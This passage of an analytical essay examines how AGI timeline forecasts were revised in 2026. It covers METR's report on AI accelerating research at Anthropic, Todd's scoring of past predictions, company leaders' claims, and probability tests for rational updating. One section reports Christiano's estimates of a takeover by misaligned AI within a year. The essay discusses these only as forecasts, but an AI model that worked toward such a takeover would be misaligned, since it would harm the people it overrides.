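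Patel's forecast may have moved by as little as a year, because the better part of a decade from early 2026 means 2031 or later and the new date is 2030 or earlier. The larger change is that Patel now considers 2027 a serious possibility.

Besides METR's report, he cited the AI companies' own figures. Over the summer, daily use of internal coding agents by the heaviest-using tenth of OpenAI's researchers rose from about $1,000 to over $7,000. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. The OpenAI figure measures how much researchers use the agents, which may not reflect how much the agents help them.

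Patel argued mainly by analogy with mathematics. Ord had pointed out that AI was proving things but showed very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel answered that AI had solved a Millennium problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them even less. Mathematicians want to understand things, so working through a list of conjectures is of limited use to them. AI companies mostly want a recipe that makes training more efficient, and persistence plus ideas borrowed from neighbouring fields may be enough to find one. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers published it in 2017, but Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier from existing ideas.

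Patel stated his old view and said when he had held it, but he didn't renounce all of it. He had argued for a year and a half that AI systems were less useful because they lacked basic learning abilities. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) stood by that argument and called it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work. He seems to have dropped the view that AI needs those abilities before it can take over AI research.

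Four days after Patel's essay, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström wrote that he was shortening his timelines too. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, gave no date, only "months rather than years" for when transformative things might happen. One of his reasons was an interview that Patel had published the day before with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano had cited METR's report, as had Patel, who also thanked Thomas Larsen, one of the AI 2027 authors, for working on the essay with him. So the November revisions are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones would be. (Mowshowitz thought that many of these people were making up for updates they should have made months before.)

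Some people became more sceptical. Tadepalli had published an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but on 22 November wrote of feeling "less and less comfortable" with that position. One reason was that Anthropic might be progressing faster because its researchers had more computing power for experiments. METR had discounted computing power for *training*, not for experiments. This revision was as open as Patel's but went in the opposite direction.

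Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, still has long timelines by the standards of this group. Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) records a conversation between Erdil and Kokotajlo on 27 November, in which Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. They disagreed mainly about a "software-only singularity", a feedback loop in which AIs keep making AI research more productive without more chips or much more real-world data. This might compress ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thought the evidence was too weak to give it more than a 10–20% chance of happening in the next three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Patel had expected a debate and was surprised by how much they agreed. Both thought the world needed a plan even if Erdil's odds were right.

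Erdil may have moved as well, but the evidence here doesn't establish whether or by how much. An earlier episode of Patel's podcast, with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, was titled "AGI is still 30 years away", and 2040 is only fourteen years away. However, an episode title isn't a median, and "AGI" may not mean the same thing as "full automation".

### How far off were the old forecasts?

In March 2025, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Many readers accused him of falling for the companies' hype. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored his forecasts and concluded that he had been too cautious. Of the article's informal projections for the end of 2026, about three were on track and three or four were too slow.

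He did the same for forecasts he made in August 2025 for a panel called LEAP, and compared them with other people's. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
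| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | AI 2027: $38 billion | About $65 billion |
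| AI solves a Millennium-type mathematics problem | AI researchers' median: about 2054; Todd: 7% by end of 2027 | September 2026 |

Three of Todd's LEAP forecasts were within his stated ranges and two were much too slow. Five forecasts are too few to say much about anyone's calibration, but Todd gave two reasons for the misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the faster trend continued. He had also thought about benchmark scores in the wrong units. On the kind of curve these scores follow, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, but he had expected that much progress to take a model from 10% to something more like 12%.

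In Todd's comparison, the general public and superforecasters, the people with the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were almost the only group that was too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd suggests that if a leader said something would happen in six months, a good estimate would have been six to eighteen. He also rates AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts, since events moved at 70–90% of the speed in its scenario.

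The ranking covers one eighteen-month period. Many of its questions also depend on the overall pace of AI progress, so anyone who was right about the pace would look good on most of them. A forecaster could also underestimate benchmark scores and still be right about AI's wider effects. Todd and most of the others expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any.

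### What the company leaders said

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives the leaders much worse marks than Todd does. By September 2026, the website had settled five prominent predictions and counted four as missed, three of them by company heads. The verdicts differ partly because the website counts a prediction as missed even if it comes true six months after its deadline. It also picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are probably not the most careful ones.

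In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, which put the deadline in September. If he meant all code written everywhere, the prediction failed. When Patel asked about it in 2026, Amodei said that it had come true at Anthropic, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview. That answer defends the prediction by narrowing it, and someone who heard the original without the words "at Anthropic" could reasonably feel that he had promised more.

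Even the narrow version is hard to check. In July 2026 Wiblin said Anthropic put the share of its code that Claude writes at 80%. The two numbers may count different things, such as all lines or only those that end up in the product. A high share also may not mean faster research. 80,000 Hours pointed out that a company whose AI writes 90% or 95% of its code might need all that help just to keep its old pace of research, because the easy ideas run out.

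Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. AI was nowhere near that if it meant beating the best people at whatever they do best. The year's most impressive result was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where Google DeepMind's system solved five of the six problems, but dozens of teenagers win gold there every year. If "smarter" only meant knowing more facts than any one person, chatbots arguably qualified long before 2025, so there was nothing to predict. The Ledger's verdict on his prediction looks right.

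The Ledger marks Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrong for saying that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. But Wiblin says programmers began to trust agents with substantial projects in December of that year, so whether Altman was wrong depends on what counts as joining.

Altman's larger claims also show how changing terms can make forecasts hard to score. In January 2025 he said that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. In July 2026 he said that the "singularity" had arrived, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Business Insider. The report defines the singularity as the moment when AI surpasses human intelligence and starts improving itself faster than people can predict or control, which would be a much bigger event than AGI. If Altman meant something milder, the second statement can't be used to judge whether the first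 was right.

Leaving a term vague has a similar effect. Anthropic has forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to work out what that would involve. Amodei's published description could be the middle or top of a range of abilities, while the forecast refers only to the start of that range. Redwood thought this reading would make Anthropic's statements pretty misleading, but couldn't rule it out. Under the current wording, Anthropic could either announce success in 2027 or postpone it.

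Two forecasts from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, show how hard it is to spot a silent revision. 80,000 Hours reports that in early 2025 he thought AGI was probably three to five years away. The Ledger lists a Hassabis forecast of five to ten years as still pending. The two ranges alone don't show whether he changed his mind, used a stricter definition on one occasion, or just answered a little differently on different days.

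### Odds of catastrophe

The Ledger's fourth miss is by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, now one of the best-known people warning about AI. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. The Ledger counts this as wrong because the number of American radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. But Hinton's forecast was about how well software would read scans, and the number of radiologists is weak evidence of that. The increase does show that his advice to stop training them was bad, however good the software was.

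Hinton's more recent forecasts have been harder to grade. TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026) reports that at a summit in New York in May 2026, he predicted that AI would surpass human intelligence in his lifetime and called for giving AI systems "maternal instincts" towards people. Because he was 78, "in his lifetime" implies a shorter timeframe than it would for a younger person, but the prediction has no date or probability.

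Christiano does give odds, and he changed them within months. He led alignment research at OpenAI, later worked on AI safety for the US government, and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. He had earlier expected slower progress than some others did. He took the other side of the bet that produced the Ledger's only hit, an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In March 2026, he wrote in a remark quoted by Wiblin that events were around the 90th percentile of his 2021 timelines. He seems to have meant that AI had advanced about as fast as in the fastest tenth of the futures he had imagined. He was admitting surprise but not necessarily error, since a good forecaster should see progress that fast one time in ten.

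His numbers since then are for slightly different things:

- On 9 September, Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He added that these were subjective beliefs and didn't come from a precise model.
- In November he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, which Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, covered. He said there was maybe a 20% chance that within a year misaligned AI would stop his listeners from living normally, because they were dead, enslaved or suffering "collateral damage".
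- On 16 November, in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He also gave superintelligence about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if nobody slowed down.

These figures aren't directly comparable, so they don't show a rise from 4% to 20% followed by a fall to 10%. The 20% includes collateral damage, which could be serious without any permanent loss of control. The 10% is given only to the nearest order of magnitude, and 4% is closer to 10% than to 1% in ratio terms, so the podcast remark alone is compatible with no change since September.

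Christiano's other remarks make it more likely that his estimate really rose. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he pointed to METR's findings and the hundreds of mathematical results that AI had produced in about a month. Both came after the September post. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that in Toronto he had called the last three to six months "extremely alarming" to people following the field closely. He was open about his reasons, but the size of the change is unclear because he gave the probability of a different event each time.

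The conditions on Christiano's forecasts are also easy to overlook. He said that a takeover would be something like a coin flip if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. That estimate probably covers the whole period of fast development, however many years it takes. Wilkins presented it as the odds for the next year or so, but a 50% chance of a takeover in that time is hard to explain if superintelligence has only a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year.

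## When is a changed forecast good reasoning, and when is it a failure?

Probability theory limits how a rational person's forecasts can move, and these limits apply much more directly to probabilities than to dates. The limits are also looser than people tend to assume when they judge forecasters by the pattern of their revisions. They tend to see a date that slips every year as an excuse, and a date that goes from 2028 to 2030 and back to 2027 as confusion.

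### Conservation of expected evidence

Before a forecaster sees new evidence about a claim, their probability for it should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each one is. This principle is called conservation of expected evidence. If the average were higher than their current probability, they would already expect the evidence to favour the claim on balance, and could raise their probability now.

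Joe Carlsmith's essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) gives an example from the days when GPT-6 was hypothetical. Someone thinks it 80% likely that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their probability today should therefore be:

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

This person is 80% sure of becoming more worried, but doesn't need to change their forecast now. The 80% chance of an 8-point rise balances the 20% chance of a 32-point fall, because 0.8 × 8 = 0.2 × 32.

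According to Carlsmith, people can predict the direction of their own next update without violating the principle, though many think otherwise. For example, someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should be 99% sure of moving up to 100%. So a forecaster whose numbers move in the same direction five times in a row hasn't necessarily done anything wrong.

The principle restricts the size of changes more than their direction. People should give at most a 1-in-*x* chance to their probability ever becoming *x* times as high. Someone who gives catastrophe a 1% chance must be at least 90% sure of never reaching 10%, since otherwise the futures in which they do would be enough to raise their average future forecast above 1%. The same limit applies to people who are nearly certain of catastrophe and might later become more hopeful.

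Carlsmith thinks he broke this rule himself. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that AI capable of causing one would arrive at 65%. Together these figures imply about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives. He soon realised that he would be far more scared than that if he were looking at such a machine, and he more than doubled his 5% estimate. In 2021 he should have thought an increase that large was less than 50% likely. Perhaps he received enough bad news in between to justify it, but he suspects the first estimate was simply wrong, in which case it is "best to just say oops". A forecaster in that position shouldn't correct only half the error to look consistent.

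Usually people should expect future evidence to support what they believe now. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely should expect to be reassured over time, and if they keep getting more worried, they may be reasoning badly. There are exceptions, including one that Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace. A passenger is on a boat heading down a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and if there isn't one, a sign at one mile will say so. A waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the passenger. The risk of death is 8% now and will probably rise to 10% at the one-mile mark, even though the passenger will probably survive. Similarly, someone who thinks that AGI is likely, but that catastrophe is unlikely even if AGI arrives, can expect their estimate of the risk to rise. But the passenger's estimate should rise by only two percentage points, and if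 it jumps to 50% when no sign appears, the missing sign can't be the whole reason.

### Dates that recede with the calendar

Each year that passes without AGI is also evidence. It rules out the earliest dates in a forecaster's probability distribution, which moves the median later by an amount that depends on the distribution's shape.

A forecaster's median date for AGI can move later even if they haven't changed their mind about anything. Suppose they think AGI has the same chance, *h*, of arriving in any year that it hasn't yet arrived. If their median is three years away, then (1 − *h*)³ = 0.5, so *h* is about 20.6%. After a year without AGI, they still give 20.6% to each following year, so the median is again three years away. The median date therefore moves one year later with each year that passes without AGI.

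Conservation of expected evidence holds throughout. At the start of 2025, this person gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. A year later, the figure will be 100% if AGI arrived in 2025, which had a 20.6% chance, and about 37% if it didn't, which had a 79.4% chance. The average weighted by these chances is 0.206 × 100% + 0.794 × 37%, or 50%, the same as the original forecast.

A forecaster might be sure that AGI will arrive between the start of 2025 and the start of 2031, and think every moment in that period equally likely. Their median is then the start of 2028. If AGI hasn't arrived by the start of 2027, four possible years are left, and the median moves to the start of 2029. The median moves six months later for each year that passes without AGI, and it can never go beyond the start of 2031.

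Real AGI forecasts are skewed, like the invented forecast in the first section's table. The medians below assume that AGI hasn't arrived and nothing else has changed.

| Forecast as of the start of | Constant yearly chance | Uniform, 2025 to 2031 | Skewed forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2028 | 2028 | Late 2029 |
| 2027 | 2030 | 2029 | Late 2030 |
| 2028 | 2031 | Mid-2029 | Late 2032 |

The median of the skewed forecast moves one year later over 2025 and 2026 combined, then two years later during 2027 alone. 2027 was the forecast's most likely year, and once it has passed, much of the remaining probability lies in a long, thin tail. A median can therefore move later by more than a year in a single year, even if the forecaster's reasoning hasn't changed.

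So the old joke that AGI is always three years away doesn't show that anyone reasoned badly. But if the yearly chance were 20.6%, ten years would pass without AGI only about 10% of the time. A forecaster whose median has been three years away for a decade should therefore suspect that their estimate of the yearly chance was too high.

The AI 2027 authors' medians moved later by two years or more between April 2025 and January 2026. By these calculations, that is too much for nine uneventful months to explain under most reasonable forecast shapes, so the reasons they gave have to account for most of it. The passage of time alone can never move a median earlier, so their moves to earlier dates in 2026 rest entirely on evidence, judgment and changes of definition. An unchanged median can also reflect an update. Kokotajlo's stayed at 2027 throughout 2023 and 2024, when the passage of time alone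 would have moved it later, so he must have been growing more confident of fast progress.

Forecasters can usually learn more from a missed intermediate prediction than from a year passing without AGI. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) described having seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant AI completing eight-hour tasks half the time by August. That didn't happen. The length of task AI could complete was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024, but there had been no very large jump. The lack of such a jump was evidence against the fastest scenarios, even though progress had sped up.

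### How much movement is too much?

A forecaster who keeps going back and forth between the same estimates is harder to defend, because rational updating rarely produces that pattern. A reader of Carlsmith's essay calculated that a rational person at 20% has at most a 2/3 chance of rising to 30%, and from there at most a 7/8 chance of returning to 20%. The chance of making that round trip ten times in a row is below half a percent.

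Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned this idea into a general test. It needs only a person's successive probabilities for a yes-or-no question, not the evidence behind them. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability *p*. Uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so people who change their minds a lot should on average end up more certain.

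The proof is short. For one step from *p* to *q*, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is:

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

The forecaster already knows *p*, and the average of *q* is *p* by conservation of expected evidence. So the right-hand side averages zero, as does the sum over any number of steps.

Suppose, for example, a forecaster gives an event a 40% chance, then 15%, then 50%. The movement is 0.25² + 0.35² = 0.0625 + 0.1225 = 0.185. The forecast has moved a good deal, but the forecaster is slightly less certain than at the start. Uncertainty rose from 0.24 to 0.25, so the reduction in uncertainty is −0.01.

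That looks bad, but it doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly. The equality holds on average over all the ways the evidence could have gone, and some of those paths involve much more movement than others. A rational forecaster could follow this path up to 21% of the time, since the first step can have a probability of at most 71% and the second at most 30%. Augenblick and Rabin also calculate how much movement a single path needs before it becomes very improbable. For someone who starts at 50%, their formula gives less than a 5% chance of total movement above 2.69, and they believe the true threshold is nearer 1.31. Reaching even 1.31 would take eleven swings of 35 points. People also tend to run this sort of check on forecasters whose swings they have already noticed, which creates a selection problem.

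The test is powerful when it pools many questions. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found that their forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who revised too much on one event tended to do so on others.

AI 2027 and most comparable forecasts give dates, and the test can't assess a series of dates without more information. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values, however much they jump around, could come from a rational person if we don't know how uncertain that person was. If we know the variance, a similar equality holds between the expected squared movement and the expected fall in variance. Suppose a forecaster's distribution has a standard deviation of eight years, and so a variance of 64. We should then expect the squared movements in the forecast to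 add up to about 64 by the time AGI arrives. Moving from 2028 to 2030 and back to 2027 contributes 4 + 9 = 13 to that total.

This is only a rough guide, because the result concerns the mean date and forecasters usually publish the median. If they think AGI may never come, there is no mean date. A proper test would need every update's probability of reaching the same milestone by the same year. That series would be hard to compile for the AI Futures Project, which has changed both its lowest milestone and its assumption about slowdowns.

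### How accurate forecasters revise

The theory describes an ideal reasoner. The best evidence on what good human forecasters do comes from a tournament that the American intelligence community's research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied 515 people in it who forecast on their own, across 481 questions that typically stayed open for about three months. The researchers randomly split each person's questions into two halves and used how the person revised forecasts in one half to predict their accuracy in the other. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is 0 for a perfect forecast, 0.5 for always answering 50%, and 2 for being certain and wrong.

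The average participant made two forecasts per question and changed their forecast by 20 percentage points at a time. People who made small, frequent changes scored 0.29 (lower is better), and those who made large, infrequent changes scored 0.43. People who made small, infrequent changes or large, frequent ones scored in between. Those who actively re-entered their old number were slightly less accurate. "Superforecasters", the top 2% each season, made about five forecasts per question after earning that title and changed them by 11 points on average.

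When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts with each change shrunk by up to 30%, accuracy got worse by as much as 4%. Enlarging the changes by 20–30% helped very slightly, and 65% of participants would have done better with larger ones. Small changes were mainly a sign that the first forecast had been good and needed little correction. Frequent changes were unrelated to the quality of the first forecast but were the best predictor of the quality of the last one.

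The organisers randomly assigned about half the participants to an hour of training on topics such as base rates and combining sources. Trained participants were about 8–10% more accurate, and their forecast changes were 12% smaller, although nobody had told them to revise in small steps.

These results seem to conflict with Augenblick and Rabin's, which came from some of the same tournament. These suggest that people moved their forecasts too little, while Augenblick and Rabin's suggest that they moved them too much. Both can be true if first forecasts are overconfident. Someone who starts at 10% when the evidence supports 40%, and then moves to 30%, has moved while becoming less certain. Augenblick and Rabin's test counts that as excess movement, even though a bigger change would have been better. If this is what happened, the main failure was the first forecast, and later changes only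 partly corrected it.

It is doubtful how far these findings apply to AGI. The tournament's questions closed within months, so participants learned how they had done, while AGI forecasters may wait decades for an answer. Atanasov and colleagues also warn that their results may not hold where large shifts are common, such as in drug trials, where the data come out in a few highly informative steps. METR's report on Anthropic was arguably such a step. If so, a forecaster would have been wrong to respond by moving a date only two months just because superforecasters make small changes.

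A later study by Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, may be more relevant. They found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in the laboratory and in betting and financial markets. So whether people were likely to revise their forecasts too much or too little in November 2026 depends on how strong METR's evidence was, which is roughly what the commentators were arguing about.

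### Were the November revisions late?

Mowshowitz thought the revisions went in the right direction but many were months overdue. METR's finding matched what OpenAI and Anthropic had been reporting about their own progress, and it also matched an extrapolation of recent trends. Mowshowitz asked what people had expected METR to report from inside Anthropic.

In terms of conservation of expected evidence, this is a complaint about people who could have predicted the report but hadn't already taken it into account. As a made-up example, suppose a SAR in 2027 is 60% likely if the companies' accounts are roughly right and 10% likely if they aren't, and METR's report shows that they are. Someone who had given the accounts a 50% chance of being right would have forecast 35% before the report and should now forecast 60%. Someone who had forecast 15% must have given the accounts only a 10% chance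 of being right. A larger jump in November therefore means that the person believed the companies less in October.

Some doubt about the companies' claims was reasonable, because they have money at stake and METR itself had judged in May that an Anthropic staff survey was weak evidence. An independent check by people with inside access deserved more weight than another company announcement, so forecasters who waited for one and then revised moderately have a good defence. A 10% level of trust is harder to defend, because Todd found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic over the previous eighteen months, while nearly everyone else had underestimated the pace of progress.

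Some forecasters had already noticed that AI progress was outpacing their predictions. In January, Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would have a time horizon of about 24 hours on METR's software tasks, up from about five. In early March, Cotra (2026) acknowledged in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this forecast was too low. Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours, which was more than half of the doublings Cotra had expected for the whole year, although the measurement was very noisy, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. The "again" in the title is worrying because someone who keeps correcting too little would be repeatedly surprised in the same direction.

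In the same post, Mowshowitz also worries that some people were overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default rather than just a serious possibility.

### Or too fast?

Tadepalli argued that people were updating too quickly. The main objection is that METR studied AI research, not the step from a SAR to superintelligence. Models like the AI Futures Project's treat this step as one more research milestone, so any evidence of faster AI research also brings their forecast of superintelligence closer. People with long timelines mostly reject that assumption, because other fields may need data that is slow to collect. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) similarly distinguishes three claims that are often made together: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will then quickly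 transform the world. Someone can accept the first claim and doubt the other two.

The best reply comes from Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, made a strong update towards early automation of AI research and a moderate one towards an "intelligence explosion", meaning that progress would then keep accelerating until it reached superintelligence. Davidson divides the feedback loop into three stages:

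1. More capable AI supplies more research labour. Recently a moderate gain in capability brought a large gain in labour, so this link is much stronger than Davidson had thought.
2. More labour produces more total research effort, unless a shortage of computing power for experiments gets in the way. Progress has roughly doubled in speed without hitting that limit, which rules out the most pessimistic views. The limit could still bite later, so this is only a small update.
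3. More effort produces more capable AI. Some of the recent speedup came from progress being easier than expected, which strengthens this link a little.

The stages also make it harder to dismiss the report. Someone who doubts that AI caused the speedup has to believe that progress was easier to come by than it had seemed, and so should update more on the third stage. (In a revised version published six days later, Davidson made the strong update conditional on taking METR's report "at face value".)

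Davidson partly answers the objection by showing that METR's findings do bear on what happens after AI research is automated, contrary to what Tadepalli suggests. But every stage in the argument is about getting better at AI research or at the benchmarks used to measure capability. If the obstacle is a shortage of data about, say, running a hospital, a faster research loop might get around it by needing less data, but METR's evidence doesn't help us judge whether it would.

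New tests from METR gave the sceptics some support. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, AI was still improving exponentially at some tasks but was weaker at those that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The evaluation-design result goes further than Tadepalli's main objection because designing evaluations is part of AI research, so the result also counts against an early SAR.

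Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the speedup, and suspects that extra compute for experiments caused much of it. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips to experiment with, so Tadepalli thinks it extremely likely that Anthropic did. According to one model, using twice the usual compute for experiments would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

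Anthropic's staff also reported working twelve times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that if the speedup were even sevenfold, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their headcount to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, which Tadepalli translates into a speedup of about 1.3. The comparison isn't quite fair, since GPT-5.2 was already useful and the answer leaves out whatever it contributed. Still, the gap between 1.3 and 12 is so wide that at least one of the figures must be badly wrong, and a question about giving up colleagues is probably harder to answer carelessly than the emoji poll Anthropic's staff answered.

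Lifland and colleagues partly answer both points. Their straight-line calculation reaches a SAR by the end of 2027 if the recent pace merely continues, whatever caused it. But the cause affects whether the pace will continue. A feedback loop should sustain itself for a while, but a surge in experimental compute lasts only as long as the company can keep adding chips at the higher rate.

The surprise that Lifland and colleagues reported can also be a reason not to make a large update. Their most aggressive model distribution had given less than 4% to an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 or more by November. Suppose METR was four times as likely to report what it did if the acceleration was that high as if it was lower. Starting from 4%, the odds go from 4:96 to 16:96, a probability of only 14%. Reaching even odds would take a ratio of 24, which is hard to believe given that METR's own range for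 the total speedup was 1.3 to 3 and that it relied on a guess for AI's share. So anyone who now accepts the 1.7 should probably also say that the 4% was too low from the start. Lifland and colleagues came close to saying this when they looked for what was wrong with their model, and if Mowshowitz is right, the companies' own statements had already been good grounds for a higher figure.

Tadepalli, too, finds people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric". Forecasters can check their own updates for this. Suppose someone was 80% sure that METR would find about a twofold speedup, and raised the chance of a SAR in 2027 by ten points when it did. To balance that, they should have been ready to cut the chance by forty points if METR had found no speedup. If such a cut seems absurd to them, either ten points was too much or they should have moved earlier, so Mowshowitz's and Tadepalli's complaints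 can both apply to the same person.

The remaining disagreement is smaller than the tone of the argument suggests. In Patel's debate, Erdil gave a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, while Kokotajlo's range starts at 50%. To move from 20% to 50%, a forecaster would need evidence that is four times as likely to appear if the explosion is coming as if it isn't. A single clear result on whether AI can do research that can't be checked automatically might be enough.

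## When does a forecast need a correction or a retraction instead of an update?

A forecaster who changes a date because METR has published new measurements is making an update. If the date changes because someone found a mistake in the code, the old date was already wrong when it was published. A correction is a public notice that identifies such a mistake and gives the corrected version. A retraction is a public notice that readers should no longer rely on the forecast at all.

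Whether a forecast comes true is a poor guide to whether it needs an update, a correction or a retraction. If someone with good reasons gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and it arrives, the forecast may still have been the best anyone could make with the evidence. A forecast of 2027 that came from typing the wrong number into a formula is unsound even if AGI arrives that year. The outcome may also take decades to arrive, whereas anyone can check the arithmetic today.

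### What was wrong with the 2025 timelines model?

In June 2025, a physicist who blogs as titotal checked the arithmetic of the two models published alongside AI 2027, in a critique that dealt mainly with the simpler one. That model extrapolated the trend in AI's time horizon, measured at 80% reliability, to estimate when the horizon would be long enough for a superhuman coder.

The horizon started at 15 minutes and took about 4.5 months to double for the first time. The authors gave 45% of the weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The waiting times then add up like this:

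4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

On this curve, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite around the start of 2029. The choice of curve matters long before that. Going from 15 minutes to about eight working years takes 16 doublings, which would take 72 months at a constant 4.5 months each but only 37 months on the superexponential curve.

titotal thought the authors had barely justified this curve, and pointed out that it behaves oddly. The 45 months depend only on the first doubling time and the 10%. Someone could start the model at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the horizon would still become infinite on the same day. titotal also fitted two different three-parameter curves to METR's data. They matched the past about equally well, but by 2030 one had gone to infinity and the other had reached only a few months.

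*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) gives a reasonable answer to the nanosecond test. An AI with such a short horizon would presumably also take longer to double it, so anyone who changes the first input should also change the second.

The 10% reduction per doubling is harder to defend. Lifland later estimated how much easier successive doublings get, without looking at what the estimates implied for the model. Comparing hours with weeks gave about 7% per doubling, and comparing weeks with years gave about 30%. Using 7% throughout would change the 45 months to 64, and using 30% would change it to 15.

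The authors admitted that their thinking had been "underdeveloped" when they published, but they kept the curve, and by December they thought 45% was too little weight to have given it. They argued that going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes skill at planning and noticing mistakes, which helps with nearly every long project. Because short tasks depend more on separate pieces of knowledge, they expected later doublings to come more easily. The two sides disagree about judgment, and neither has shown that the other made an error. Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, was thankful for the critique but thought that in several places it demanded too close a match with past data.

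The model did contain a clear error, though, which titotal exposed by running it backwards. The model uses a multiplier for how much AI speeds up AI research, which rises from 1.1 at the start to 8.5 when a superhuman coder arrives. Lifland meant the multiplier minus one to grow by a constant factor, from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway through, the multiplier would then be 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87. The code instead grew the whole multiplier by a constant factor, which gives √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. So the simulations greatly overstated how much AI sped up research in the middle years. When run backwards, the code gave multipliers below 1, which would mean that the AI tools of 2022 made researchers slower than having no AI at all. Fixing this bug alone made the median arrival date for a superhuman coder nine months later.

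The model also left out most of the effect of research getting harder as the easy ideas run out. Lifland's revised version, dated May 2025, tracked research labour and the amount of research already done. Its dates were generally one to two years later, though it changed other things too, so the omission may not explain the whole shift. Leaving the effect out was closer to an error than to a simplification, because the effect was well known and could only make the dates later. Every model leaves things out, and an openly stated simplification isn't a mistake. Lifland also apologised for putting the revised version online without announcing it.

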